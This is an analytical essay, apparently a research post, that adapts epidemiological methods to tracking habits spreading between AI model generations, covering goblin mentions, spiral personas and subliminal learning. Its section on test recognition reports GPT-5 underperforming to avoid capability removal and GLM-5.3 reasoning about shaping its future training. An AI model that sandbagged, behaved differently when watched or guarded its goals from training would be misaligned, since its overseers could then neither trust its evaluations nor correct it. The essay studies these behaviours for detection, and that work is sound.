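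These are small numbers for a popular chatbot. Even if only one response in a million contained "goblin", searching 28 million responses from before the launch and 28 million from after it would satisfy the stricter test. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the rise unless OpenAI searched a small sample. It is harder to judge whether a 175% rise was unusual, because OpenAI didn't report how much other rare words changed with the same launch. The researcher who suggested the two words had also already noticed them, and people tend to notice words that happen to have increased.

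The missing starting prevalence has only a modest effect on lead time, because the calculation uses its logarithm. At 2.75-fold growth per release, a hundredfold error in the starting prevalence changes the answer by about four and a half releases. The prevalence also has an upper limit, because by the earlier estimate fewer than 4 in 100 ChatGPT responses contained a goblin in March 2026. From there, 2.75-fold growth would have taken at least three more releases to reach half of all responses.

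The growth factor is the less certain part of the forecast. In PC Gamer's figures, growth from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was about fortyfold in the Nerdy personality but only 1.64-fold in the default one. A behaviour starting at 0.1% prevalence would reach 50% in two such steps at the first rate and in 14 at the second.

Outsiders could try to estimate the prevalence from public conversations. OpenAI compared the rates of undesirable behaviours in WildChat, a public collection of chats, with the rates in its own traffic. The two sets of rates corresponded across four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is too rough to detect a 2.75-fold rise by comparing a WildChat estimate for one model with the production rate of the next. But a lead-time forecast at that growth rate would be off by at most about 2.4 releases.

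### How well have epidemic alarms worked?

Epidemiologists often express a warning as the probability that R exceeds 1. Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, give a formula for this probability under the method of Cori and colleagues. With the usual prior, it equals the probability that a Poisson variable whose mean is the total infectiousness plus 0.2 is no larger than the number of new cases. If 12 cases lead to 18, the probability that R exceeds 1 is 96%. This standard requires far fewer cases than the 80 and 120 above because the formula treats the earlier count as exact, starts from a prior that favours growth and doesn't require 80% power.

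Parag and Donnelly simulated five diseases with perfect reporting and compared real-time estimates with estimates that also used later data. The real-time estimates detected a return to growth about one generation interval late, a delay at least 5 to 10 times as long as for detecting a decline. Growth usually resumes when cases are few and the counts are noisy, whereas control measures usually take effect when cases are plentiful. Parag and Donnelly conclude that governments may need to act early and accept some false alarms.

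A developer can reduce the noise by sampling more responses, which a health agency can't do with infections. But if the behaviour spreads only from one release to the next, a warning delayed by one generation still comes after another model has trained on it.

The most detailed record of real alarms comes from Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues (2023), in *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*. They studied COVID-19 in 97 US counties from January 2020 to January 2022. They counted an outbreak as starting when the probability that R exceeded 1 rose above 95% and stayed there for at least two weeks. Because they used R to define the outbreaks they were trying to predict, the study doesn't test R as an alarm.

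One study compared three alarms on 367 outbreaks. The simplest went off whenever weekly cases rose. Another used Google searches for "How long does covid last?", and the third combined sources such as searches, social media posts and case counts. An alarm counted as early if it came one to six weeks before the outbreak.

| Alarm | Early | On time or up to two weeks late | No alarm | False alarms |
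|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any weekly rise in cases | 337 | 24 | 6 | 617 |
| One search term | 237 | 55 | 75 | 374 |
| Combined sources | 254 | 56 | 57 | 110 |

The combined system gave early warning of 69% of outbreaks and raised less than a fifth as many false alarms as the simplest rule. Stolerman and colleagues count only 10 of its 57 failures as missed outbreaks, because the signal rose in the other 47. It did not reach the alarm threshold in those cases, so someone waiting for the alarm would have missed all 57 outbreaks. Their count of false alarms also leaves out 36 cases in which infections rose only mildly after the alarm. With those included, about a third of the combined system's alarms were not followed by an outbreak.

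Some early warnings would have occurred by chance. The counties averaged nearly five outbreaks each in two years, so roughly a quarter of all weeks fell in the six weeks before an outbreak. A rule that raises alarms as often as the simplest rule does will usually raise at least one in those six weeks.

The combined alarm also learned from each county's earlier outbreaks. It gave early warning of 66% of outbreaks before December 2021 and 87% of those after, when the Omicron variant was spreading. Few developers have a comparable record of past habits to learn from. But a comparison of rollouts like OpenAI's is far less disruptive than closing schools, so a developer can reasonably investigate more false alarms than a health agency can.

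## Does a rising count show that a behaviour feeds itself?

A developer can measure a rise precisely without knowing which of four main causes is behind it. The behaviour may feed itself, with each model learning it from the previous model's outputs. Something outside that loop may keep producing it, such as human text or a reward that the developer applies to every model. Users may have changed what they ask for. Or the detector may have started to catch a larger share of cases.

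The remedy depends on the cause. Filtering a habit out of the training data won't help for long if a reward recreates it in every new model, and removing the reward may not be enough if the data already contain examples of the habit.

### Checking the users and the detector first

According to CDC's *Lesson 6*, a training text on outbreak investigation, epidemiologists establish that an outbreak exists, verify the diagnosis and settle on a case definition before they look for causes. A developer can make similar checks by running the current detector on the old model's stored responses and by giving the old and new models the same prompts. If the rise remains after both checks, it comes from the model.

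A change in users can have a large effect on the count. Since Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as others, doubling Nerdy's share of responses from 2.5% to 5% would have raised total mentions by about 66% with no change to the model. Dividing by the number of responses wouldn't remove this effect, because it comes from the mix of responses.

### A common source or an epidemic?

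Epidemiologists distinguish outbreaks in which people infect one another from outbreaks in which everyone catches the illness from the same source. The CDC describes three typical curves, though real outbreaks rarely fit any of them exactly. After a single contaminated meal, cases rise quickly to a peak, and most occur within one incubation period (the time from infection to symptoms). If the contaminated food stays on sale, cases rise gradually and may level off, as they did in a US salmonella outbreak from peanut butter in 2008. When people infect one another, the classic curve has increasingly tall peaks, one incubation period apart.

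A standing reward resembles the peanut butter because it acts on each new model separately, so no model has to learn the habit from another. But in training, the spacing of the peaks can't distinguish the two causes, because prevalence changes with each release in either case.

### Growth with R below 1

Many pipelines probably combine an outside source with some feedback, which can mislead an estimator. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company trains a model only on human text, then takes 40% of each successor's training data from the previous model, through a filter that favours the behaviour with a selection ratio of 2. With perfect fidelity, R is 0.4 × 1 × 2 = 0.8, so the behaviour can't sustain itself. Its prevalence, measured in multiples of the human-text level, still rises.

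| Model generation | Prevalence | From human text | From the previous model | Growth factor | True R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 0.60 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 0.8 |
| Eventually | 3.00 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 0.8 |

An estimator that ignores importation counts every case as caused by the previous model. Its estimate of R is 1.4 at the first step, then falls towards 1 but never below it. The true R is 0.8, so each imported case leads to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases in total, including itself, and prevalence settles at 5 × 0.60 = 3 times the human-text level.

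The falling growth factor doesn't show that R is below 1. With a selection ratio of 4 instead of 2, R is 1.6, and the growth factor still falls at first, from 2.2 to 1.87 and then 1.75. The size of each increase is more informative, because if the imports stay constant and the behaviour is rare, each increase is R times the one before. In the table the increases are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.26, whereas with an R of 1.6 they would be 1.20, 1.92 and 3.07.

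This test needs a lot of data because it compares small differences between noisy counts. If samples from the first three models contained 1,000, 1,400 and 1,720 cases, the estimate of R would be 0.8 with a 95% range of about 0.5 to 1.3. The company would also have to keep its data mix, filter and rewards the same for all three models.

### How epidemiologists separate imported cases

A more direct method is to label each case by its origin. Creswell, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneity in the onwards transmission risk between local and imported cases*, adapted the estimator of Cori and colleagues for labelled data:

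expected new local cases = R × (past local cases + ε × past imported cases)

As in the renewal equation, the generation interval determines how much each past case counts. The number ε is how infectious an imported case is compared with a local one. Imported cases appear only on the right side of the equation, because they can infect local people but were not infected by them. In the first step of the table, 0.80 local cases followed 1.00 earlier case, so R is 0.8.

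Leaving imported cases out of the data is also a mistake. *Onset of a pandemic*, a study of swine flu's arrival in Israel, estimated R at 1.06 when it treated imported cases separately and 1.27 when it counted them as local. The 95% range for the second estimate, 1.17 to 1.37, wrongly seemed to rule out decline. Deleting the imported cases gave almost the same result, 1.26, because the infections those cases had caused stayed in the data and the estimator attributed them to other people.

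The estimate of R also depends on ε. In the four regions covered by *EpiRegress*, including New Zealand and Singapore, the average imported case caused only 0.02 to 0.10 local cases. When there were many imported cases, standard software estimated R to be below 1 if it treated them as being as infectious as local cases, and above 1 if it left them out.

Creswell and colleagues used data in which health workers had recorded each case's likely origin. In Ontario, COVID-19 cases counted as imported if the patient had travelled outside the province in the 14 days before symptoms began. MERS cases counted as imported if the patient had probably caught the virus from an animal. Without such records, analysts sometimes infer imports from the case counts. *Predicting increases in COVID-19 incidence to identify locations for targeted testing* does this by looking for days with far more cases than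 would be expected from local spread. This method can detect a sudden burst of imports but not a steady inflow like the one in the table.

### Mpox in Los Angeles

Virus genomes can replace travel histories, because viruses from the same local chain of infection are closely related. *Viral introductions and return to baseline sexual behaviors maintain low-level mpox incidence* (Paredes, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used genomes to explain why mpox persisted in Los Angeles County after its 2022 epidemic. Monthly cases had fallen from 1,033 in August 2022 to 31 in November. Over the next two years, cases continued without surging again, which might suggest an R close to 1.

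Paredes and colleagues placed 497 mpox genomes from the county in a family tree with 7,362 from elsewhere. They found 287 separate local clusters, 131 of which contained a single genome. New introductions made up about 20–30% of cases in 2023 and 2024. In a simulation that matched the number of diagnosed cases, the median R was only 0.53. Each chain of infection soon died out, but new ones kept starting and overlapping, so the disease seemed to sustain itself. In an earlier version of the simulation, which had no continuing introductions, mpox disappeared.

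The value of 0.53 is less certain than the conclusion that R was below 1. If the number of cases is steady and imported cases are as infectious as local ones, imports make up a share 1 − R of all cases, so a share of 20–30% implies an R of 0.7 to 0.8. Paredes and colleagues regard their count of introductions as a lower bound, which may explain part of the gap between this range and 0.53. Their estimate from the genomes also had wide uncertainty and stayed close to 1 after they removed the effect of imports, so the figure of 0.53 depends on the simulation and the cluster sizes.

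Halving the introductions in the simulation roughly halved the total number of cases. The final prevalence in the table would also halve, because it is proportional to the imports. When R is below 1, a developer can therefore reduce a behaviour substantially by removing its outside source, without changing how the company reuses model text.

### Labels for training data

The equivalent of a travel history is a record of where each training example came from. It would show whether a person or a model wrote the text, which model, what instructions the model had, and which filter or reward selected the text. Text written by people or by other companies' models would count as imported.

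The record has to cover examples that don't show the behaviour, because a habit can pass through text that never mentions it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only outputs made of digits and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated this for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls every time. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation trained on numbers and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers, so there were no imports. From the first generation to the tenth, the average growth factor was about 0.90, which is a rough value of R. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three starting models because much of their output passed the filter, so other models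 may transmit the preference less well.

A *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices, could serve as the genome. Vo and colleagues cite work in which a model trained on watermarked text picked up a faint trace of the watermark that a purpose-built test could detect. Finding such a trace would show that the new model had learned from the old one's outputs, but not that a particular habit had come from them.

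### What caused the goblins?

There is good evidence that the Nerdy reward was a source of the goblins. The goblins were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, but that alone would be weak evidence because its instructions also asked for playful language. However, the reward also tended to be higher for outputs with creature words than for other outputs from the same task, which the instructions can't explain.

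We can learn little about training from the drop in GPT-5.4's goblin mentions after OpenAI retired Nerdy. If Nerdy's users had switched to other personalities and seen goblins mentioned at the usual rate for those personalities, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. Retiring Nerdy changed the prompts, which would have had much the same effect whether the habit came from the instructions, the reward or reused text.

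During training, the habit rose in parallel in responses without the Nerdy instructions, so it spread beyond the condition in which OpenAI applied the reward. This isn't evidence that reused text spread the habit, because the same weights produce both kinds of response, and rewarding one kind can directly change the other.

The evidence for reused data comes from GPT-5.5, which had creature words in its fine-tuning data and used them more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without the Nerdy personality, which suggests that the model picked up the habit elsewhere. However, OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's training included the Nerdy reward. It may have, because training began before anyone had traced the creature words to that reward. The comparison also uses ordinary traffic, and people may use the two models for different things.

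Later models may not show whether the behaviour fed itself, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the training data. If the goblin references don't return, either change could be the reason. The reward probably started the growth, and reused text may have added to it, but no published evidence shows that R between model generations was above 1.

### The spiral personas

In 2025, many chatbot users began to post mystical writing about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness, which they attributed to a persona that had "awakened" in their chatbot. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds of accounts, mainly on Reddit, and found almost no cases before January 2025, then a few a month, and a sharp rise from the start of April.

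One explanation is contagion. Users posted "seeds", prompts designed to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. They also shared "spores", collections of text that define one persona well enough to recreate it. Many published manifestos with the stated aim of reaching the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) documents a similar route within one person's chats, where the user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it.

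The rival explanation is that one model tended to produce these personas and many people encountered it separately. Lopez's own observations support this. The vast majority of cases started with GPT-4o, and the boom followed an update to that model on 27 March. Some users were upset to find other people posting insights they had thought were private, which suggests that they had not copied one another. The wave subsided after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August, although the company brought it back within days.

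The timing fits both explanations, because an update that makes a model produce a persona unprompted could also make it more receptive to seeds. Retiring the model would then remove both the source and the most susceptible host. The similarity of the personas is also weak evidence of contagion, because two personas can sound alike without one descending from the other. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) showed that an idea planted in one AI agent can spread to others through ordinary messages. But when they optimised different ideas for spreading, the same language of consciousness, resonance and mirrors kept appearing, largely regardless of the idea.

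If the manifestos did reach training data, they probably wouldn't set off growth by themselves. Roe and colleagues implanted a "mystical bliss" trait written in this style, with talk of "the Spiral" and "the Flame". Like most traits in those experiments, it rarely grew without repeated preference training.

GPT-4o's own tendencies seem to explain most of the pattern, with seeds adding some cases. We have no basis for estimating R, because nobody has counted how many new personas a typical seed produces, and the number of Reddit posts reflects how many people chose to publish. To check whether one persona came from another, a researcher could look for arbitrary details that two chatbots would be unlikely to invent separately, such as a long string of symbols, and ask whether the later user had seen the earlier post. Lopez found that users had often started with a seed, but only a few full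 transcripts were available.

### Cutting the loop

For a habit that may pass between model generations, the decisive experiment is to train the successor with and without its predecessor's outputs:

1. Train one version of the successor on the planned data.
2. Train another version in which different text replaces everything the predecessor wrote. Keep the rewards and all other settings the same.
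3. Repeat both with several random seeds.
4. Count the behaviour in both versions with the same prompts and the same detector.

Any consistent difference between the two versions is due to the predecessor's outputs. If the replacement text is free of the behaviour, R is the difference in prevalence divided by the predecessor's prevalence. For generation 2 in the table, the usual version would score 1.72 and the second version 0.60, so R is (1.72 − 0.60)/1.40 = 0.8. If the replacement were ordinary human text, the second version would score 1.00 and the same calculation would give 0.51, so the analyst would have to allow for the cases that the replacement text contributed.

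Removing only the outputs that show the behaviour would answer a narrower question, since the owl preference was passed on through numbers alone. Vo and colleagues also ran a control chain for two generations, using the same steps but starting from a model with no implanted preference. A developer could copy this control to check whether the pipeline produces the behaviour by itself.

When a reward is also a suspect, the developer needs four versions, with and without the reused outputs and with and without the reward. The two causes may depend on each other. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B took up hacking only when it had both cheating examples in its fine-tuning data and a faulty reward, so neither was the sole cause. (The examples came from another company's model, so they were imports.)

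The developer may not have to repeat pretraining. If the reused text enters during fine-tuning, as it did with GPT-5.5, all versions can start from the same pretrained model. Sampling adds little to the cost, since about 16,000 responses from each version would usually be enough to tell 1.72 from 0.60 if the human-text level were 0.1%. Variation between training runs is a bigger problem, because models trained the same way except for the random seed can misbehave at very different rates, as those from the two Olmo-7B runs did.

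The prompts for the final count should include more than one set of system instructions. Under the default instructions, the tenth-generation models in the owl experiment still mentioned owls about a fifth of the time. When Vo and colleagues removed those instructions, the mentions stopped, but the models' internal activity was still shifted towards that of the owl-preferring models on every prompt. A developer who tested only without the instructions would have wrongly concluded that the preference had disappeared.

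## Which assumptions of epidemic methods fail in training?

One can measure R experimentally by training a successor with and without its predecessor's outputs. An epidemic estimator instead infers R from a series of counts, which works only if infections are separate events that occur over many overlapping generations, under conditions that change slowly. The counts must also detect a steady share of infections, and counting infections must not affect them. Training doesn't fully satisfy any of these assumptions, though some violations are easier to correct than others.

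### One model is one host

The estimator of Cori and colleagues treats every infection as a separate random event, so more cases give a more precise R. A million responses from one release aren't separate in this sense, because the same weights produced them all. We can use them to measure that release's behaviour precisely, but we learn very little from them about how the next release will behave.

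Suppose a habit appears in 1,000 of a million responses from one model and 1,500 of a million from the next. If we account only for counting error, the growth factor is between about 1.4 and 1.6. But the habit's prevalence would probably change if the company retrained either model with a different random seed. If the logarithm of prevalence varied between such runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the growth factor that the training recipe typically produces could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 3.5. Sampling a billion responses wouldn't narrow this range, but training each model four times would narrow it to about 0.99 to 2.3.

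The narrow range is still useful for judging whether this particular model shows the habit more than the last one did, which can be enough to start an investigation. Any claim about R needs the wide range, because R describes the training process rather than a single model.

Runs can also differ in how well they pass a habit on, even when the habit is equally common in all of them. In the owl experiment, Vo and colleagues trained eight teacher models that differed only in their random seed and the examples it selected. All eight named owls every time, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter, and could therefore train a student, ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

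Responses to the same prompt resemble one another too. One of the tenth-generation models gave three answers to each of 20 prompts and mentioned owls in 12 of the 60. If the answers were independent, the 95% range for the rate would be about 10% to 30%. Vo and colleagues resampled whole prompts instead and got 7% to 35%. Resampling by prompt needs no extra data, and it matters most when a developer draws many responses from few prompts.

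### A handful of generations

COVID-19 went through dozens of overlapping generations in a few months, so its daily counts formed a fairly smooth curve. The prevalence of a model behaviour instead stays flat between releases and then jumps.

Daily counts make this worse because they look like plenty of data. Suppose a habit appears in 100 of each day's sampled responses for 90 days, and then in 200 a day after a new release. An analyst who assumed a generation interval of exactly one week would estimate an R of 1 for three months, 2 for one week, and then 1 again. On day 100 the growth would seem to be over, although the next model might already be training on responses that show the habit twice as often. If the company moved its users to the new model over two weeks, the count would climb smoothly from 100 to 200 and look like contagion.

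Recording the model version with each response fixes both problems, because the analyst can then count by model instead of by day. But the resulting series is very short. A straight line fitted to the log-odds of four releases leaves only two degrees of freedom, so a 95% range extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. With three releases, the multiplier is 12.7.

Saved checkpoints provide many more data points, but they track the loop inside one training run, not the loop between generations. A trait's strength at a checkpoint can also be a poor guide to its strength at the end of the run. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked traits in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters as they trained on another model's outputs, and found that a trait can strengthen and then weaken within a run.

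### Transmission that changes with every release

Cori and colleagues assume that R stays constant within each window of data. A company may change its rewards, data mixture and even architecture between releases, and all of these can change R.

R can change sharply from one release to the next, so an estimate that pools several releases can mislead. In the simple model above, R is the share of training data that the previous model wrote, times fidelity, times the selection ratio. Suppose the share is 30%, fidelity is perfect and the selection ratio is 4, so R is 1.2. For the next release, the company cuts the share to 20%, and R falls to 0.8. For the third, it introduces a reward that raises the selection ratio to 7, and R rises to 1.4. Pooling the first two steps would give an R of about 1, which is wrong for both and doesn't predict the third. New variants of a virus also change transmission,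 but they take weeks to displace the old ones, whereas a new reward affects the whole of the next model at once.

The growth factor can change even when the training recipe stays the same. Vo and colleagues repeated identical steps for ten generations. The share of answers that mentioned owls was multiplied by an average of 0.86 per generation from the first to the fifth, and by 0.93 from the fifth to the tenth. Extrapolating the earlier rate would have predicted 14% in the tenth generation, but the measured share was 21%. Even with ten generations, far more than most developers will have, Vo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the preference was slowly disappearing or levelling off.

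The fix is to measure transmission again after each change rather than assume it has stayed the same. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research et al., 2026) introduces a framework for quantifying how much each pressure in reinforcement learning makes a trait more or less common. A developer would still need to measure separately how reused text passes the trait to the next model.

### Habits that pass through clean data

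Epidemiologists can tolerate missing most infections as long as the share they detect stays the same. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through data in which nobody can detect it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. The owl experiment repeats their basic design, in which a student model trains on number sequences generated by a teacher model that prefers a particular animal. Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher its preference through instructions or training, and compared the student with a control student trained on an unmodified model's numbers.

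The students picked up the teacher's preference. Brodsky reports in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that the effect also appeared with computer code and worked solutions to maths problems. When the teacher had learned to misbehave, students trained on its correct-looking reasoning began to give misaligned answers too. But numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano and had no effect on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Cloud told Brodsky that developers therefore need to worry only in the limited number of settings where teacher and student come from the same base model.

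Independent researchers have reproduced the effect, with large differences between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) extended it to politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved Trump, a Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Qwen students also became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals.

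A classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.53 (chance is 0.5).

Any estimate of R that relies on counting cases in the training data is unreliable, because a behaviour can spread through data that shows no visible sign of it. A developer searching the number sequences in the owl experiment would have found no cases and concluded that transmission had ended, although the preference persisted for ten generations. Filtering out every visible case therefore doesn't guarantee that R is zero. Counting the behaviour in successive models' own answers still works, as long as the developer asks questions that reveal it.

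Sometimes even a model's answers don't show the trait, as happened when the tenth-generation models ran without their usual system instructions. Vo and colleagues calculated the average difference between the internal activity of a tenth-generation model and that of the original model, then added this difference to the original model's activity. At the highest strength, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers under the same conditions. The tenth-generation models were like carriers without symptoms, whom health agencies look for using blood tests. The closest equivalent here is a probe of internal activity, but building this one required knowing which trait to look for.

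### How far does hidden transmission reach?

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation for the shared-base limit. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and a student trained to imitate the teacher's numbers learns a similar shift. The same direction means something else in a different model, so a student built on that model doesn't learn the preference from the numbers. In Qwen, the traits that students learned were mostly those that the researchers could also produce by adding the shift directly. Adding the shift didn't produce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn any of these four preferences from the numbers.

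Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The *rank* sets the size of the add-on. In their tests, Qwen mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning. A student trained from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned them 21% of the time at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

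Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small model whose developers also released versions with different starting weights and data orders. They used these versions to test what teacher and student need to have in common. They counted how many students chose the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student did.

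| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row contains far more such students than chance would produce, so hidden transmission doesn't require a shared origin. A shared origin makes it much stronger, though the last column overstates the typical effect because it leaves out the students that didn't beat the controls. Hidden transmission is therefore strongest when a company builds several releases on one base model. If the company then pretrains a new base, transmission may weaken abruptly, which would also change R between releases.

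Tang and colleagues also found that teachers with about the same preference can pass on different amounts of it. They trained some teachers on documents that made them prefer bears, then trained students to match the teachers' word probabilities. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start substantially reduced the transfer, though the teachers were about as biased. So two models with the same prevalence can have different values of R.

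Hidden traits can pass from teacher to student even when the student never trains on the teacher's text. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge that preferred one of two animals scored the lists, and the scores were the only reward. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, text and animals, two failed a validity check and 17 showed a reliable shift towards the judge's animal. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by only about 7%, and the students hardly changed which animals they named. Judges from another model family had no detectable effect.

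The size of these effects matters more for an early warning system than how strange they are. The teachers in these experiments had very strong preferences. No published test appears to have used a teacher that showed a habit in only 1% of its responses, which would presumably have a weaker effect.

Several groups are trying to detect hidden traits without knowing them in advance. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) trains students on several unrelated tasks and looks for a weight change common to all of them. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) feeds a summary of a dataset's internal representation into a model and searches an open vocabulary for biases. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the weight changes a dataset induces correlate with the hidden trait. Developers can't yet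 use any of these signals as a case count.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a virus, a language model might behave differently because someone is testing it, and then the share of cases that tests detect can change from one release to the next.

Suppose a kind of cheating doubles from 1% of responses in real use with an old model to 2% with a new one. The old model never recognises a test, but the new one recognises half of them and doesn't cheat in those. Tests would show 1% for both models, and the estimated growth factor would be 1. If the new model recognised three-quarters of the tests, the cheating would seem to have halved.

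There is evidence that models reason about tests, but too little to calculate a correction. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having its capabilities removed. OpenAI has reported that after reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about its situation could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. The bias could go in either direction, because recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. A model may correctly identify a safety test but wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction, including the dangerous ones.

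A model's reasoning about its own training is a further complication. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe such reasoning, which Apollo Research noticed in ordinary tests that mentioned neither training nor future models. GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later. Højmark and Newman think the goals it seemed to be protecting were ones it believed its developers wanted. They worry that a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way, by behaving well only during training. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning.

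If such reasoning became common, it would affect transmission as well as detection, because a model's choices in training help determine which behaviours the reward reinforces. So far, researchers have observed it occasionally but have not published rates. It matters for cheating and deception, but probably very little for a habit like mentioning goblins, which a model has no obvious reason to hide.

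Detection can also change simply because the system instructions do. The wolf preference appeared in 50% of answers under Qwen's usual system instructions, 13% with no instructions, and 20% with instructions naming ChatGPT. A developer who rewrote the system instructions between releases could create or erase a trend this large.

Gostic and colleagues suggest flagging estimates of R as potentially biased for a few weeks after a known change in data collection. By that standard, a developer would have to flag its estimates after every release. Keeping prompts and instructions fixed helps with the ordinary causes of such changes. If models recognise tests, replaying real conversations and searching training transcripts can help. Højmark and Newman argue for studying models throughout training, not just at the end.

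### Developers who change what they measure

When developers act on an alarm, they lose the evidence that would show whether it was correct. Health agencies have the same problem because they also act on their estimates. Suppose a developer raises ten alarms, filters the training data after each one, and none of the ten habits becomes common. This would happen whether all ten alarms were false or all ten were correct and the filters worked.

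The problem gets worse if developers train against the detector. A model penalized for writing "goblin" might learn to write "imp" instead. The count would drop to zero while the habit continued, and the growth estimate would make the intervention look successful. The simplest protection is to measure with a second detector that developers never use in a reward or a filter.

To find out what would have happened without the intervention, a developer can train a comparison model, perhaps a small one, that doesn't get it. A before-and-after comparison may not be enough, as Kim and Choi's study of judges' hidden preferences shows. They paired each run with a twin that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge with a different favourite animal. Both twins changed a lot for reasons unrelated to either animal. The standard deviation of those shared changes was 1.4 to 8.5 times the effect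 of the judge's preference, so without the twin, they would often have hidden the effect.

### What can developers do that health agencies can't?

A developer who has kept old checkpoints can sample them again with the latest detector and as many prompts as necessary, whereas an epidemiologist who discovers a new disease can test last year's population only where someone stored samples.

This also removes a known bias. Gostic and colleagues point out that the Cori method often overestimates R early in a series, because the calculation leaves out infections from before the first recorded date. Suppose the current model learned equally from its two predecessors, and the three models show 20, 30 and 45 cases in equal samples. Total infectiousness is the average of 20 and 30, so R is 45/25 = 1.8. If the developer started counting only at the second model, the 20 would be missing, total infectiousness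 would be half of 30, and R would seem to be 45/15 = 3.

Researchers can measure more than prevalence with old checkpoints, because they can run experiments on them that a health agency could not run on people. Tang and colleagues used saved pretraining checkpoints as teachers and students, and found that some passed on preferences well but were slow to acquire them, while others were the reverse.

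Developers can also search the training data, as OpenAI did for creature words, and they can train again with one thing changed. But a search finds only what is visible in the text, and repeated full-scale training runs are very expensive, so most reruns will use smaller models or repeat only the later stages of training. Outsiders usually can't do any of this for a commercial model, so their position is closer to an epidemiologist's.

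### Which estimates still work?

A change in log-odds between two models is the most dependable number a developer can calculate. It requires the same prompts and a stable detector, but not a generation interval, independent hosts or any theory of transmission. However, it depends heavily on the starting level, as van der Weijden and colleagues note. The rise from 0.06% to 78% in mentions of Trump is a change of about 8.6 in log-odds, while a rise from 40% to 78% would be a change of only 1.7. The developer should therefore report the two prevalences as well.

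Comparing groups of responses, such as those from different personalities, also works well, and here the shared weights help. If a training run happens to favour a habit everywhere, the habit rises in every group, and much of that chance effect cancels out in the comparison. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for example, the growth factor for goblin mentions was about 24 times as large in the Nerdy personality as in the default one. A model-wide rise in goblin mentions would not explain such a gap. The comparison doesn't give a value of R, but developers can use it to decide which rewards and instructions to examine first.

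The uncertainty range has to match the claim. For the habit that rose from 1,000 to 1,500 cases in a million, a developer could say that the new model shows it 1.4 to 1.6 times as often as the old one. A claim about the training recipe needs a wider range, because results vary between runs. With the variation assumed here, the same recipe might typically produce anything from a fall of a third to a 3.5-fold rise. Two releases are not enough to tell whether the habit reinforces itself.

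## Which other methods could warn earlier or more clearly?

Epidemiologists also track changes in log-odds when variants of a virus compete, so their record shows how well such trends work for forecasting. Other methods look for signs that appear before a behaviour spreads, but most require the developer to know what to look for.

| Method | What a developer needs | Earliest useful moment |
|---|---|---|
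| Relative growth, as with virus variants | Counts of each type from several models or checkpoints | When the type is common enough to count |
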